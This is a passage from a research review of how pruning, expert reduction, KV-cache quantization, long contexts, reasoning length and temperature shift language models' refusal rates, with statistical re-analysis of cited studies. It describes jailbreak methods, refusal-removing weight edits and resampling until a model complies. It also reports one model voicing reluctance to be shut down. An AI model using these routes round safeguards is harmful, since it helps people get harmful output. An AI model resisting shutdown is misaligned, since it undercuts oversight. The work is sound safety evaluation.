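| 30% | 0 | 25 |
| 40% | 4 | – |

The paper reports the GCG result at 30% sparsity as statistically significant, with p = 0.03. That value matches a two-proportion z-test, which relies on an approximation that is poor with only ten prompts per model. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a two-sided p of about 0.087. The paper also compares four pruned models with the original, so the probability that at least one would differ this much by chance is higher still. The result also fits poorly with the main experiment, where refusals of the hand-written jailbreaks had already fallen below the unpruned level by 30% sparsity. Hasan and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack calls for stronger regularization. Chance is a simpler explanation, especially since the attack again succeeded on four of the ten prompts at 40% sparsity.

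In the template test, the four versions of the model refused 5,699, 5,704, 5,706 and 5,695 of 5,720 prompts, or between 99.56 and 99.76%. The paper points out that refusals again peak at 20% sparsity, but the 20% sparse model refused only seven more prompts than the unpruned one (p of about 0.3). Even the largest gap, 14 failures against 25, has a p of about 0.11 if the prompts are treated as independent.

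The remaining evidence is the rise and fall in LLaMA-2 Chat on the paper's own jailbreaks, with weaker support from Vicuna. The AdvBench tests add almost nothing. No replication on newer models appears to have been published.

### Other pruning experiments

Some researchers expect safety to fall, never improve, as sparsity rises. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a review of models that run on local devices, argues that pruning makes the internal representations of harmless prompts and jailbreaks more similar, so the model confuses them more often. This is nearly the opposite of the regularization account, in which pruning helps the model focus on the harmful part of the prompt.

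Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tested Probe Pruning, a method that chooses what to remove separately for each batch of prompts. They scored how accurately each pruned model refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. At prune ratios of 0, 15 and 30%, accuracy was 100, 70 and 62% for LLaMA-2 Chat and 100, 89 and 82% for Qwen2.5-14B. The 100% scores are assumed, because Patel and colleagues treat the unpruned model's behaviour as the best possible. Their scores therefore could not have shown an improvement like the one in Hasan and colleagues' experiment. The fall in accuracy between the 15 and 30% prune ratios is still evidence of harm, although the text and the table differ on LLaMA-2's score at 30% (57.5 or 62.4%).

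In the same experiment, another metric, the toxicity of LLaMA-2 Chat's replies, peaked at a prune ratio of 20% and then fell. Patel and colleagues warn that heavily pruned models may write flatter, less coherent text that a toxicity classifier rates as harmless. That would fit the willingness-times-ability model, in which safety seems to recover because the language model can no longer do much.

In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) pruned image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Their method learns which connections matter for robustness, removes the rest and then retrains what is left. This retraining lets the classifiers tolerate far more pruning than the chat models could.

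| Network and dataset | Unpruned | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 51.9 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| WRN-28-4, SVHN | 60.1 | 62.8 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| WRN-28-4, SVHN, smallest weights removed | 60.1 | 59.4 | 53.4 | 45.3 |

The numbers are the percentages of attacked images that the network still classified correctly. VGG-16 only lost robustness, but WRN-28-4 became more robust before becoming less robust. When Sehwag and colleagues pruned WRN-28-4 by removing the smallest weights instead, its robustness no longer rose. A reversal can therefore depend on the pruning method even when the network, data and sparsity are the same.

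The choice of weights matters even more when someone tries to remove safety. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which deleting 1 to 5% of neurons, chosen for their role in safety, badly weakened a model's refusals but left its general abilities mostly intact. WANDA doesn't select weights by their role in safety, which may be why LLaMA-2 Chat refused more after losing a fifth of its attention weights.

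### Running fewer experts

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Their mixture-of-experts layers each contain dozens of small networks called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. An operator can speed the model up by changing one line of configuration to use fewer experts per token, without deleting any weights.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tried this on nine models with 472 harmful requests. The main comparison covered seven models and kept about two thirds of the experts each token would normally use. Under a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, the share of harmful replies changed as follows.

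| Model | Experts kept | Harmful replies, all experts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | −5.3 |

This is good evidence of a reversal between models. The three large increases are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Potraghloo and colleagues also report significant decreases for Qwen3 and Moonlight. Rerunning the unmodified models with the prompts in a different order never changed the rate by more than 2.75 points. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight are especially comparable because both have 26 mixture-of-experts layers with 64 experts each and normally use six experts per token.

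The two models combine their experts' outputs differently. Moonlight rescales the weights of the chosen experts to a fixed total, so dropping two experts leaves the total unchanged. DeepSeek-V2-Lite doesn't rescale, so the remaining experts contribute less overall. Under this jailbreak, harmful replies rose significantly in at least one setting for all five models that don't rescale, but for only one of the four that do. However, Ling-lite, which rescales, got significantly worse, by 6.8 points, under another jailbreak that dictates the reply's opening words. In a further test, Potraghloo and colleagues kept every expert and only reduced their combined weight, and harmful replies rose in all three affected models.

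Most of the damage happens while the model processes the prompt and writes the first eight tokens of its reply. Running all the experts for that stretch, and fewer after it, reduced the three large increases to changes of between −0.6 and +1.3 points. A 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy but gave 8.5 points fewer harmful replies, so lost ability alone doesn't explain the increases.

Qwen3's safety also reverses direction as experts are switched off. Compared with the original model, which uses eight experts, it gave fewer harmful replies with six and significantly more with two. LLaMA-2 Chat shows a similar pattern, but Qwen3's accuracy collapsed at two experts. The judge also counted many partial answers as harmful, and human annotators checked only Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The improvement at six experts is therefore easier to trust than the decline at two. In OLMoE,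 by contrast, harmful replies kept increasing as experts were switched off, by 9.5 points with six active and 36 points with four.

### Lowering the precision of the attention cache

When a model processes a token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer compares a query with all the earlier keys and averages the values, weighted by how well their keys match. The keys and values are stored in a cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step, but the cache grows with the context. Operators often shrink it by rounding its entries to fewer bits, while keeping the model's weights at full precision.

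*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) lowered the precision of the KV cache step by step in eleven models. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench's 320 harmful requests that were refused, as judged by the model WildGuard.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
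| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 50.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 50.6 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 57.8 | 24.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5 | 36.2 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.9 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 8.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 44.1 | 43.1 | 47.2 | 33.4 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63.1 | 63.8 | 58.1 | 35.3 | 7.2 |
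| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 62.8 | 18.1 | 35.3 | 18.4 |

Three models refused clearly more often at 3 bits and far less often at 2 bits. The refusal rates of Gemma-2-9B and Mixtral held steady and then fell sharply, while DeepSeek-7B's fell at every step. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell sharply at 4 bits, partly recovered at 3 and then fell again.

Xu and colleagues focus instead on the conditional flip rate: of the requests a model refuses at 16 bits, the share it complies with at lower precision. Their plain flip rate divides the same flips by all requests, although the HarmBench table mistakenly prints the conditional rate in both columns. Neither measure counts requests that switch from compliance to refusal. They report, for instance, that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench at 4 bits. The refusal rates imply that it lost 50 refusals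 and gained 44, so its overall refusal rate fell by only about one point.

At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on HarmBench rose by 11 points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 17). The model answered 25 of the 209 requests it had previously refused, but refused 61 of the 111 it had previously answered, for a net gain of 36 refusals. The conditional flip rate of 12% counts only the lost refusals, so on its own it suggests a decline in safety. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise or for the larger drop of 42 points at 2 bits.

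### Whether the 3-bit rise reflects refusal

A model with a damaged cache might refuse more because it has become cautious, or it might write nonsense that the judge labels as refusal. The paper's human check doesn't distinguish between the two, because annotators were instructed to label garbled text as a refusal. Perplexity on ordinary text helps distinguish them, as does the share of 250 harmless prompts refused on XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

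| Model | Harmless prompts refused, 16 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity, 16 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 30.4% | 6.4 | 31.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 12.0% | 22.4% | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 4.4% | 14.8% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Llama's rise doesn't look like a straightforward improvement. Refusals of harmless prompts went up by 23 points, twice as much as refusals of harmful ones, and perplexity almost quintupled, so some of the new refusals could well be broken text. The model could still tell the prompts apart to some extent, since it switched to refusing 55% of the harmful requests it used to answer, compared with a net 25% of the harmless ones. Finding out how many of the 61 new refusals are real would require reading them.

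Mistral-Small is a better candidate for a real reversal. Its perplexity rose by only a fifth, so most of its replies were probably still coherent, and it still refused all but five of the 203 requests it had originally refused. It seems to have become more cautious in general, declining 47 more harmful requests and 26 more harmless ones.

The labels are harder to trust at the lowest precisions. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of about 45,000, which suggests that it could barely produce language. Yet the judge labelled 97% of its replies to harmless prompts as refusals and 82% of its replies to HarmBench requests as compliance. In a small sample of AdvBench replies, human annotators also found that it complied with about 90% of the requests it had refused before. Such useful replies are hard to reconcile with such a high perplexity, and the paper doesn't resolve the conflict.

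### The proposed cause

Xu and colleagues trace the loss of refusals to how rounding treats channels, the individual positions in a key or value. A few outlier channels vary much more than the rest, and if all channels share one scale, the outliers set the step size. Suppose the widest channel spans 20 units and a channel that matters for refusal spans 1. At 3 bits there are seven steps, each 2.9 units wide, so the narrow channel can take at most two values and loses most of its information. With its own scale, its steps would be 0.14 units wide.

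To test this, Xu and colleagues found each model's most sensitive layer and measured how many flips disappeared when every channel there got its own scale. Gemma-2-9B had only three flips, and all of them disappeared. A larger test supports this result. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut Gemma's conditional flip rate on AdvBench at 2 bits from 92% to 2.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, separate scales in the first layer removed only about half of the flips, but keeping the first two layers at 16 bits reduced the flip rate at 4 bits from 90% to 2%.

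The explanation also accounts for opposite results in two models. Xu and colleagues applied a rotation that spreads the outliers' range across all channels before rounding. At 2 bits, this lowered Gemma's flip rate from 92% to zero but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 80% to 92%. They argue that Qwen's refusals depend partly on the outlier channels, which the rotation dilutes. The theory predicts the size of an effect less reliably. DeepSeek-7B scored almost as high as Gemma on the channel test, but KIVI, a rounding method that gives each key channel its own scale, removed only 22% of its flips at 2 bits.

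The number of bits therefore does not fully describe the setting. At 2 bits, Llama-3.1-8B refused 80% of AdvBench requests with KIVI and 41% with the simpler method. At 8 bits, evenly spaced rounding flipped 0.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, while two floating-point formats in a widely used serving program flipped 7% and 30%.

None of this explains why refusals rose at 3 bits. The paper's mathematical model treats rounding as random noise that turns refusals into compliance. But as with rounding errors in the weights, noise also turns some answers into refusals, so refusals could rise overall if enough answered requests were close to the boundary between the two. Llama gained 61 refusals and lost 25, which fits this explanation but would also fit a rounding error that systematically favours refusal. Adding random noise of the same size to the cache would help distinguish the two, since randomising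 the error's direction should remove its effect only if the error is systematic.

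## Experiments that lengthen the context or raise the temperature

Context length and temperature affect a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The context also grows as an agent works, so partway through a job it can exceed the lengths that testers tried.

### Padding an agent's task with filler

Hadeliya and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, whose refusal rates moved in opposite directions as filler text grew. They took the tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks an agent to do harmful jobs, such as fraud or disinformation, with simulated versions of tools like a search engine. It also includes harmless jobs, which show how much of its ability a model keeps. To make sure lack of skill didn't limit the models, the researchers chose the easiest version of each of the 44 harmful tasks, which gives detailed instructions and names the tool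 to use first.

The filler was one of four kinds: random tokens, fiction, reference text on the task's general subject, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. It came either before or after the task. The table shows results for random tokens placed after the task, at lengths of up to 200,000 tokens. Tests of GPT-5 stopped at 150,000, and GPT-4.1-nano was also tested at 800,000.

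| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Harm score | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40%, lower again at 800,000 | Fell to about a third | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Rose up to 50,000, then fell back to its starting level | Fell by 10 points |
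| GPT-5 | Very high throughout | Low, with a slight fall | Stable up to 10,000, the longest test |

For Grok 4 Fast at 200,000 tokens, the paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10%, but its results section says the rate had halved, which would make it about 40%. The rate fell under either figure. With 44 tasks, the margin of error on such a change is roughly 15 to 20 points, so Grok's fall and GPT-4.1-nano's rise of about 35 points are both too large to be chance, and the trend reverses between the two models.

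The evidence for turning points within a model is weaker. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate fell back at 800,000 tokens, but by then the model did about equally badly on harmful and harmless tasks. DeepSeek's refusal rate fell and then rose, but the fall was small enough to be noise.

Refusal rates are also hard to compare across the four models. GPT-4.1-nano judged its own responses and those of DeepSeek and Grok. GPT-4o judged GPT-5's responses with stricter instructions, because GPT-5 often offers a harmless alternative instead of refusing outright. The researchers also accessed the models through commercial services that may apply their own safety filters, which could account for part of a trend.

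### What the extra refusals mean

Much of the fall in GPT-4.1-nano's harm score came from lost ability rather than greater safety. The share of harmful tasks that the model didn't refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, or to 0.63 of its earlier level. Its score on harmless tasks, which measures ability, fell by half. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.32, close to the observed fall to about a third. The calculation is approximate because an agent that refuses halfway through a task can still earn credit for the steps it completed.

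Grok 4 Fast refused far less often at 200,000 tokens, but it did less damage because it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. The drop in refusals would matter in a model that could still complete tasks at that length.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers many of the new refusals. They question how useful the refusal rate is as a safety metric when testers can't identify the trigger. The rate also doesn't show when an agent refused. Some agents refused only after using a tool, when they might already have gathered information for the harmful task. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok.

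The content and position of the filler also matter. GPT-4.1-nano kept the highest harm score when the filler was fiction, followed by reference text, random tokens and other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability more slowly when the filler came before the task, possibly because the instructions were then closer to where the model had to act on them. An agent on a long job probably has the worse arrangement, because the results of its work accumulate after the original instruction.

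### Documents related to the request

People usually give a model documents related to the task, unlike random filler. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subject, which averaged 5,424 words. They tested 16 models, which are now well behind the best. They counted a case as safe only if the model responded safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after.

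Every model did worse with the documents than with the instructions alone. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2% safe to 13.4%, and GPT-4o from 73.7% to 40.4%. The scoring rule exaggerates the gap, because a model given a document has to pass twice, once in each placement. Even if the two results were independent, a model that passes 74.2% of the time would pass both 55% of the time, so the rule explains at most about a third of Llama's fall.

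To test the effect of length, Lu and colleagues took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and built shorter versions from the paragraphs most relevant to the risk. The safety of the Llama 3.1 models declined steadily as the context grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply between no context and about 500 words, then hardly changed. A test that began at 500 words would therefore show a clear effect of length in the Llama models and almost none in the GPT-4o models, though neither pattern is a reversal.

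In this design, relevance falls as length grows, because the shortest contexts contain only the most relevant paragraphs. In a separate test with 400 instructions, Lu and colleagues compared no context with three equally long contexts: random words, an unrelated document and the relevant document. All four models were least safe with the relevant document, although the kind of context made little difference for the Llama models. GPT-4o's safety could therefore have stayed flat because extra length lowered it while diluted relevance raised it.

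In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared 100 harmful requests written out in full with versions whose aim the model had to infer from information scattered through the context. They added up to 64,000 tokens of text from books and counted a reply as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful request. When the request was written out, 15 models averaged 100% safe replies without added text and 95% at 64,000 tokens. When the models had to infer the aim, the average was 55% without added text, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000.

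The averages hide opposite trends in some models. The table gives the percentage of safe replies for seven of the models, averaged over three versions of the test that require different kinds of inference.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
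| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 50 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 19 | 22 |

Twelve of the 15 models were less safe at 64,000 tokens than without added text, but Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash were safer. Their gains of 16 and 14 points exceed the margin of error even if the three versions of each request are counted as one observation, so these two models probably did become safer. GPT-5.1's safety score fell by 22 points and then rose by 11, which would be a reversal within one model. The fall is clear, but the recovery is less certain. Its margin of error is about 8 points if all 300 replies at each length are independent, but about 14 if the three versions of a request always succeed or fail together.

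A model can also score as safe by failing to work out what the context implies. Fu and colleagues checked for this by hiding harmless aims in the same way. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of them at every length, while the share of harmful ones it answered safely fell from 89% to 48%. They found a similar pattern for GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash. The check therefore supports the finding that these three models became less safe as the context grew. It doesn't show whether Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash became more careful or lost track of the scattered information.

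### Longer reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lengthens their context. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how much reasoning they asked for and tested models on 15 sets of safety-related questions. One set, on survival instinct, includes a question about whether the model is okay with being unplugged because the developers have built a better assistant.

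As reasoning got longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71 to 72% for DeepSeek R1. Claude tended to answer that it had no preference when it didn't reason first, but with long reasoning it often described a reluctance to be turned off, while questioning whether the feeling was genuine.

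This is weak evidence of a reversal between models. Gema and colleagues chose the survival questions because their trends were clear, and most results on the other 14 sets were flat or noisy. With so many combinations of model and question set, a few would show a trend by chance. The rise for o3 is also small, and what a model writes about being turned off may not predict what it would do. On questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models gave fewer safe answers with some reasoning than with none, but further reasoning made little difference.

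More reasoning helped in Fu and colleagues' test. When GPT-oss-120b had to infer the aim without any added text, it gave 72%, 91% and 92% safe replies at low, medium and high effort. With 64,000 tokens added, the figures were 12%, 40% and 63%. (The paper also gives an average of 27% for low effort across all three lengths, which can't be right if these figures are, since even 0% at the remaining length would make the average 28%.) The effect of context length depends on reasoning effort, since adding 64,000 tokens lowered the safe rate by 60 points at low effort and 29 points at high effort.

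The model's reasoning suggests that higher effort helps because it makes the model more likely to recognize harm. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b put the pieces together without recognizing the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. But Fu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which long reasoning weakened refusals or steered models towards harmful compliance. Perhaps reasoning helps when the harm is hard to spot but can hurt when it is obvious from the start. Testing both kinds of request on the same models would show whether that is right.

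### Temperature and unstable labels

Temperature most clearly affects how consistently a model responds to the same prompt. Larsen collected 70,080 replies from four models and labelled each as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which five replies at the same temperature did not all receive the same label.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
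|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 |

Instability was concentrated in requests whose harm is debatable. For 89% of the 112 prompts involving copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of 20 replies received the most common label. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was that unstable. The results may therefore be more informative about which copyright requests models accept than about the most dangerous requests.

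Labelling also accounts for some of the changes. Across all temperatures, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did if partial compliance counts as refusal. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. These inconsistent labels explain at least 9 of the 81 label changes for Qwen2.5 at temperature 0.

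Unstable prompts still matter when someone can ask again. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, the model complied at least once in 20 replies. For the median of these combinations, a person would need two tries on average to get a compliant reply.

### Fewer harmful replies, or just garbled ones

Compliance did not rise with instability. It was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, compared with an average of about 7% over the three lower temperatures, based on Larsen's totals. Larsen suspects that incoherent text is the reason. If so, the result depends on how the judge labelled that text. None of the judge's three labels was for garbled replies, and labelling them as refusals or partial compliance would make the model look safer than it was.

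In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 70.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's completions were garbled at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2, under the model's standard sampling settings. Larsen never raised the temperature above 1, but let the model choose any token, however unlikely, and allowed replies four times as long, which makes garbling more likely. The objection is plausible, but it remains a guess without a count of garbled replies at temperature 1.

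For the main experiment, the researchers switched Llama to a sampling method that excludes unlikely tokens and keeps the text coherent. For each of seven models, they sampled ten replies to every prompt that the model refuses under greedy decoding. The table gives the percentage of these prompts with at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
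| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 18.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9 | 25.8 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Raising the temperature above 1 therefore does turn some refusals into compliance, even when garbled text doesn't count. But the measure starts from prompts that the model refuses, so it doesn't count switches from compliance to refusal and could rise even if the overall refusal rate stayed the same. Some of the refused prompts were also harmless, and answering those is an improvement.

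### How many replies a test needs

Larsen estimated how many replies a tester needs per prompt by checking how often the majority label of one or three replies matched the majority label of all five. The figures are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Temperature | One reply | Three replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| 0.3 | 95.1 | 97.4 |
| 0.7 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| 1 | 90.3 | 94.8 |

At temperature 0, one reply is enough for more than 97% agreement with the full set of five. Three are enough at 0.3, while 0.7 and 1 require all five. High temperatures probably require more than five, because the full set agrees with itself by definition. For example, if a model refuses a prompt 60% of the time and complies otherwise, a majority of five replies will comply 32% of the time.

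Estimating an overall refusal rate is easier than labelling each prompt correctly, because one reply per prompt gives an unbiased estimate. A prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time counts as a refusal in 60% of tests. A tester looking for a turning point in the overall rate would do better to add new prompts than to repeat old ones. Repeating prompts is more useful for finding which ones are unstable and how often a persistent user would succeed.

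### Temperature across model families and precisions

The effect of temperature may differ between model families. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave 440 unsafe instructions to Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B and versions of both that were fine-tuned on ordinary questions and answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share of instructions that the Llama-based models carried out, but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

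The difference is suggestive at best. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds, and the ranges at the two temperatures overlapped considerably. In the most extreme case, a Llama model carried out between 73% and 82% of the instructions, depending on the seed. A researcher with only one run could have concluded that temperature made Llama safer. Even if it is real, an effect in only one of the two model families is not a reversal.

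Operators often compress a model and raise its temperature at the same time, so any harm the two changes do to safety might compound. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected about 322,000 replies, 2,000 for each combination of model, bit width and temperature, and had six models judge them.

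Seven of the nine models had the same or lower attack success in their 4-bit builds as in the originals. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This is good evidence that 4-bit quantization doesn't generally weaken safety, but not that it improves it. If quantization had no effect and each model's attack success were equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven of the nine would avoid an increase about 9% of the time.

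Higher temperatures mostly made decisions less stable, as in Larsen's tests. Prasad and Pal's measure of label changes reached 53% at temperature 1 for vulnerable models, even where average attack success changed modestly.

Quantization and higher temperature did not systematically compound. Suppose attack success is 10% for the original model at temperature 0, 14% after quantization alone and 16% at temperature 1 alone. If the 4- and 6-point increases simply added up, attack success would be 20% with both changes. Prasad and Pal's index of compounding, which is negative when the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. In most cases the combined damage was smaller than that sum, though the positive values mean a few combinations may be slightly worse.

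## Audits of quantized models, and an experiment on why they disagree

To audit quantized models, researchers run the same prompts on many builds and on the original models, then report how much each build's scores differ from the original's. An audit covers a wider range of builds than a step-by-step experiment on one model, but the builds can differ in rounding method, precision and the software that runs them, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change. Results from audits since 2024 conflict on whether 4-bit quantization weakens safety, has no effect on it or sometimes improves it.

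### The early audits

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2, LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna, three 13-billion-parameter models that are now outdated. They scored eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as privacy, toxicity and fairness, from 0 to 100. Quantizing the models to 8 bits lowered scores by less than 3 points.

Hong and colleagues then made 4-bit and 3-bit versions of LLaMA-2 Chat with GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that are still common. Both use a sample of text, called calibration data, to limit the accuracy lost to rounding. GPTQ goes through the model layer by layer and chooses rounded values that keep this loss small. AWQ finds the weights that matter most on the sample text and protects them.

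At 4 bits, no aspect lost more than 5 points, while fairness and ethics each gained more than 5. The ethics score, which measures how well a model recognizes immoral actions, rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. This improvement vanished at 3 bits.

Better moral judgement explains only part of this. In one of the four ethics tests, the prompt includes a sentence that presents an immoral action as acceptable, and the 4-bit GPTQ build was misled by it less often. In the other three, the build mainly gave more answers in the required form, where the original had often given none. The 8-bit build appeared fairer because it failed to answer more than half of the questions, for men and women alike.

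Scores also depended on the calibration data. Hong and colleagues repeated the 3-bit and 4-bit builds with three random samples of text, and some GPTQ scores varied by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by up to 15 at 3 bits. Two builds of the same model, made with the same method at the same precision, can therefore differ by more than many of the effects that audits report.

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 66 versions of four models, using six quantization methods and four safety benchmarks. Four of the methods round a finished model, and the other two apply rounding during training. No method was consistently the safest across benchmarks, precisions and models, though the two training-based methods tended to do worse.

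Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) reach a more negative conclusion in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*. They report that quantization consistently degrades fairness and safety, and that safety suffers most in languages other than English. But their fairness scores did not always fall. All five quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better than the original on a measure that combines stereotyping with language ability. For Gemma-7B, one method raised a fairness score from 0.487 to 0.551, while AWQ lowered it to 0.412.

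Prosvirnin and colleagues, whose refusal figures appeared at the start, also tested their six models at 8 and 4 bits. None of the six gave more harmful replies at 4 bits than at 16, and the largest change was a fall of 2.9 points. Gemma 2 9B gave seven harmful replies out of 313 at 16 bits, one at 8 bits and seven at 4 bits. This looks like a reversal, but a difference of six replies is too small to establish one.

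The largest fall in harmful replies came from a version of Qwen3-4B whose weights had been edited to remove its refusals. At 4 bits, the share of its replies that were harmful fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, and an internal measure of how well it distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones rose from 0.59 to 0.68 (0.5 is chance). Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly erased the edit. If so, the same rounding could make a tampered model safer and an ordinary one less safe. The internal change is fairly convincing, but the change in behaviour is a difference of only nine replies.

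### Builds that keep their quality and lose refusals

Developers often check a quantized build's general quality first and test its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar examined this practice with 51 combinations of model and precision, including the unquantized baselines, across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Most of the builds are GGUF files, a format that people use to run models on their own computers, and the rest are five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. The digit in a GGUF level's name, such as Q4_K_M, gives the approximate number of bits per weight.

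Nine builds kept or improved their quality while their refusal rates fell by at least 10 points. Kadadekar measured quality with BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference answer. The table gives changes in points.

| Build | Quality | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
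| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A developer who looked only at the quality column would have approved all nine. Chance probably doesn't explain most of these falls. Every change in refusals is a multiple of 1/220, which suggests 220 prompts per build and a margin of error of at most about 9 points.

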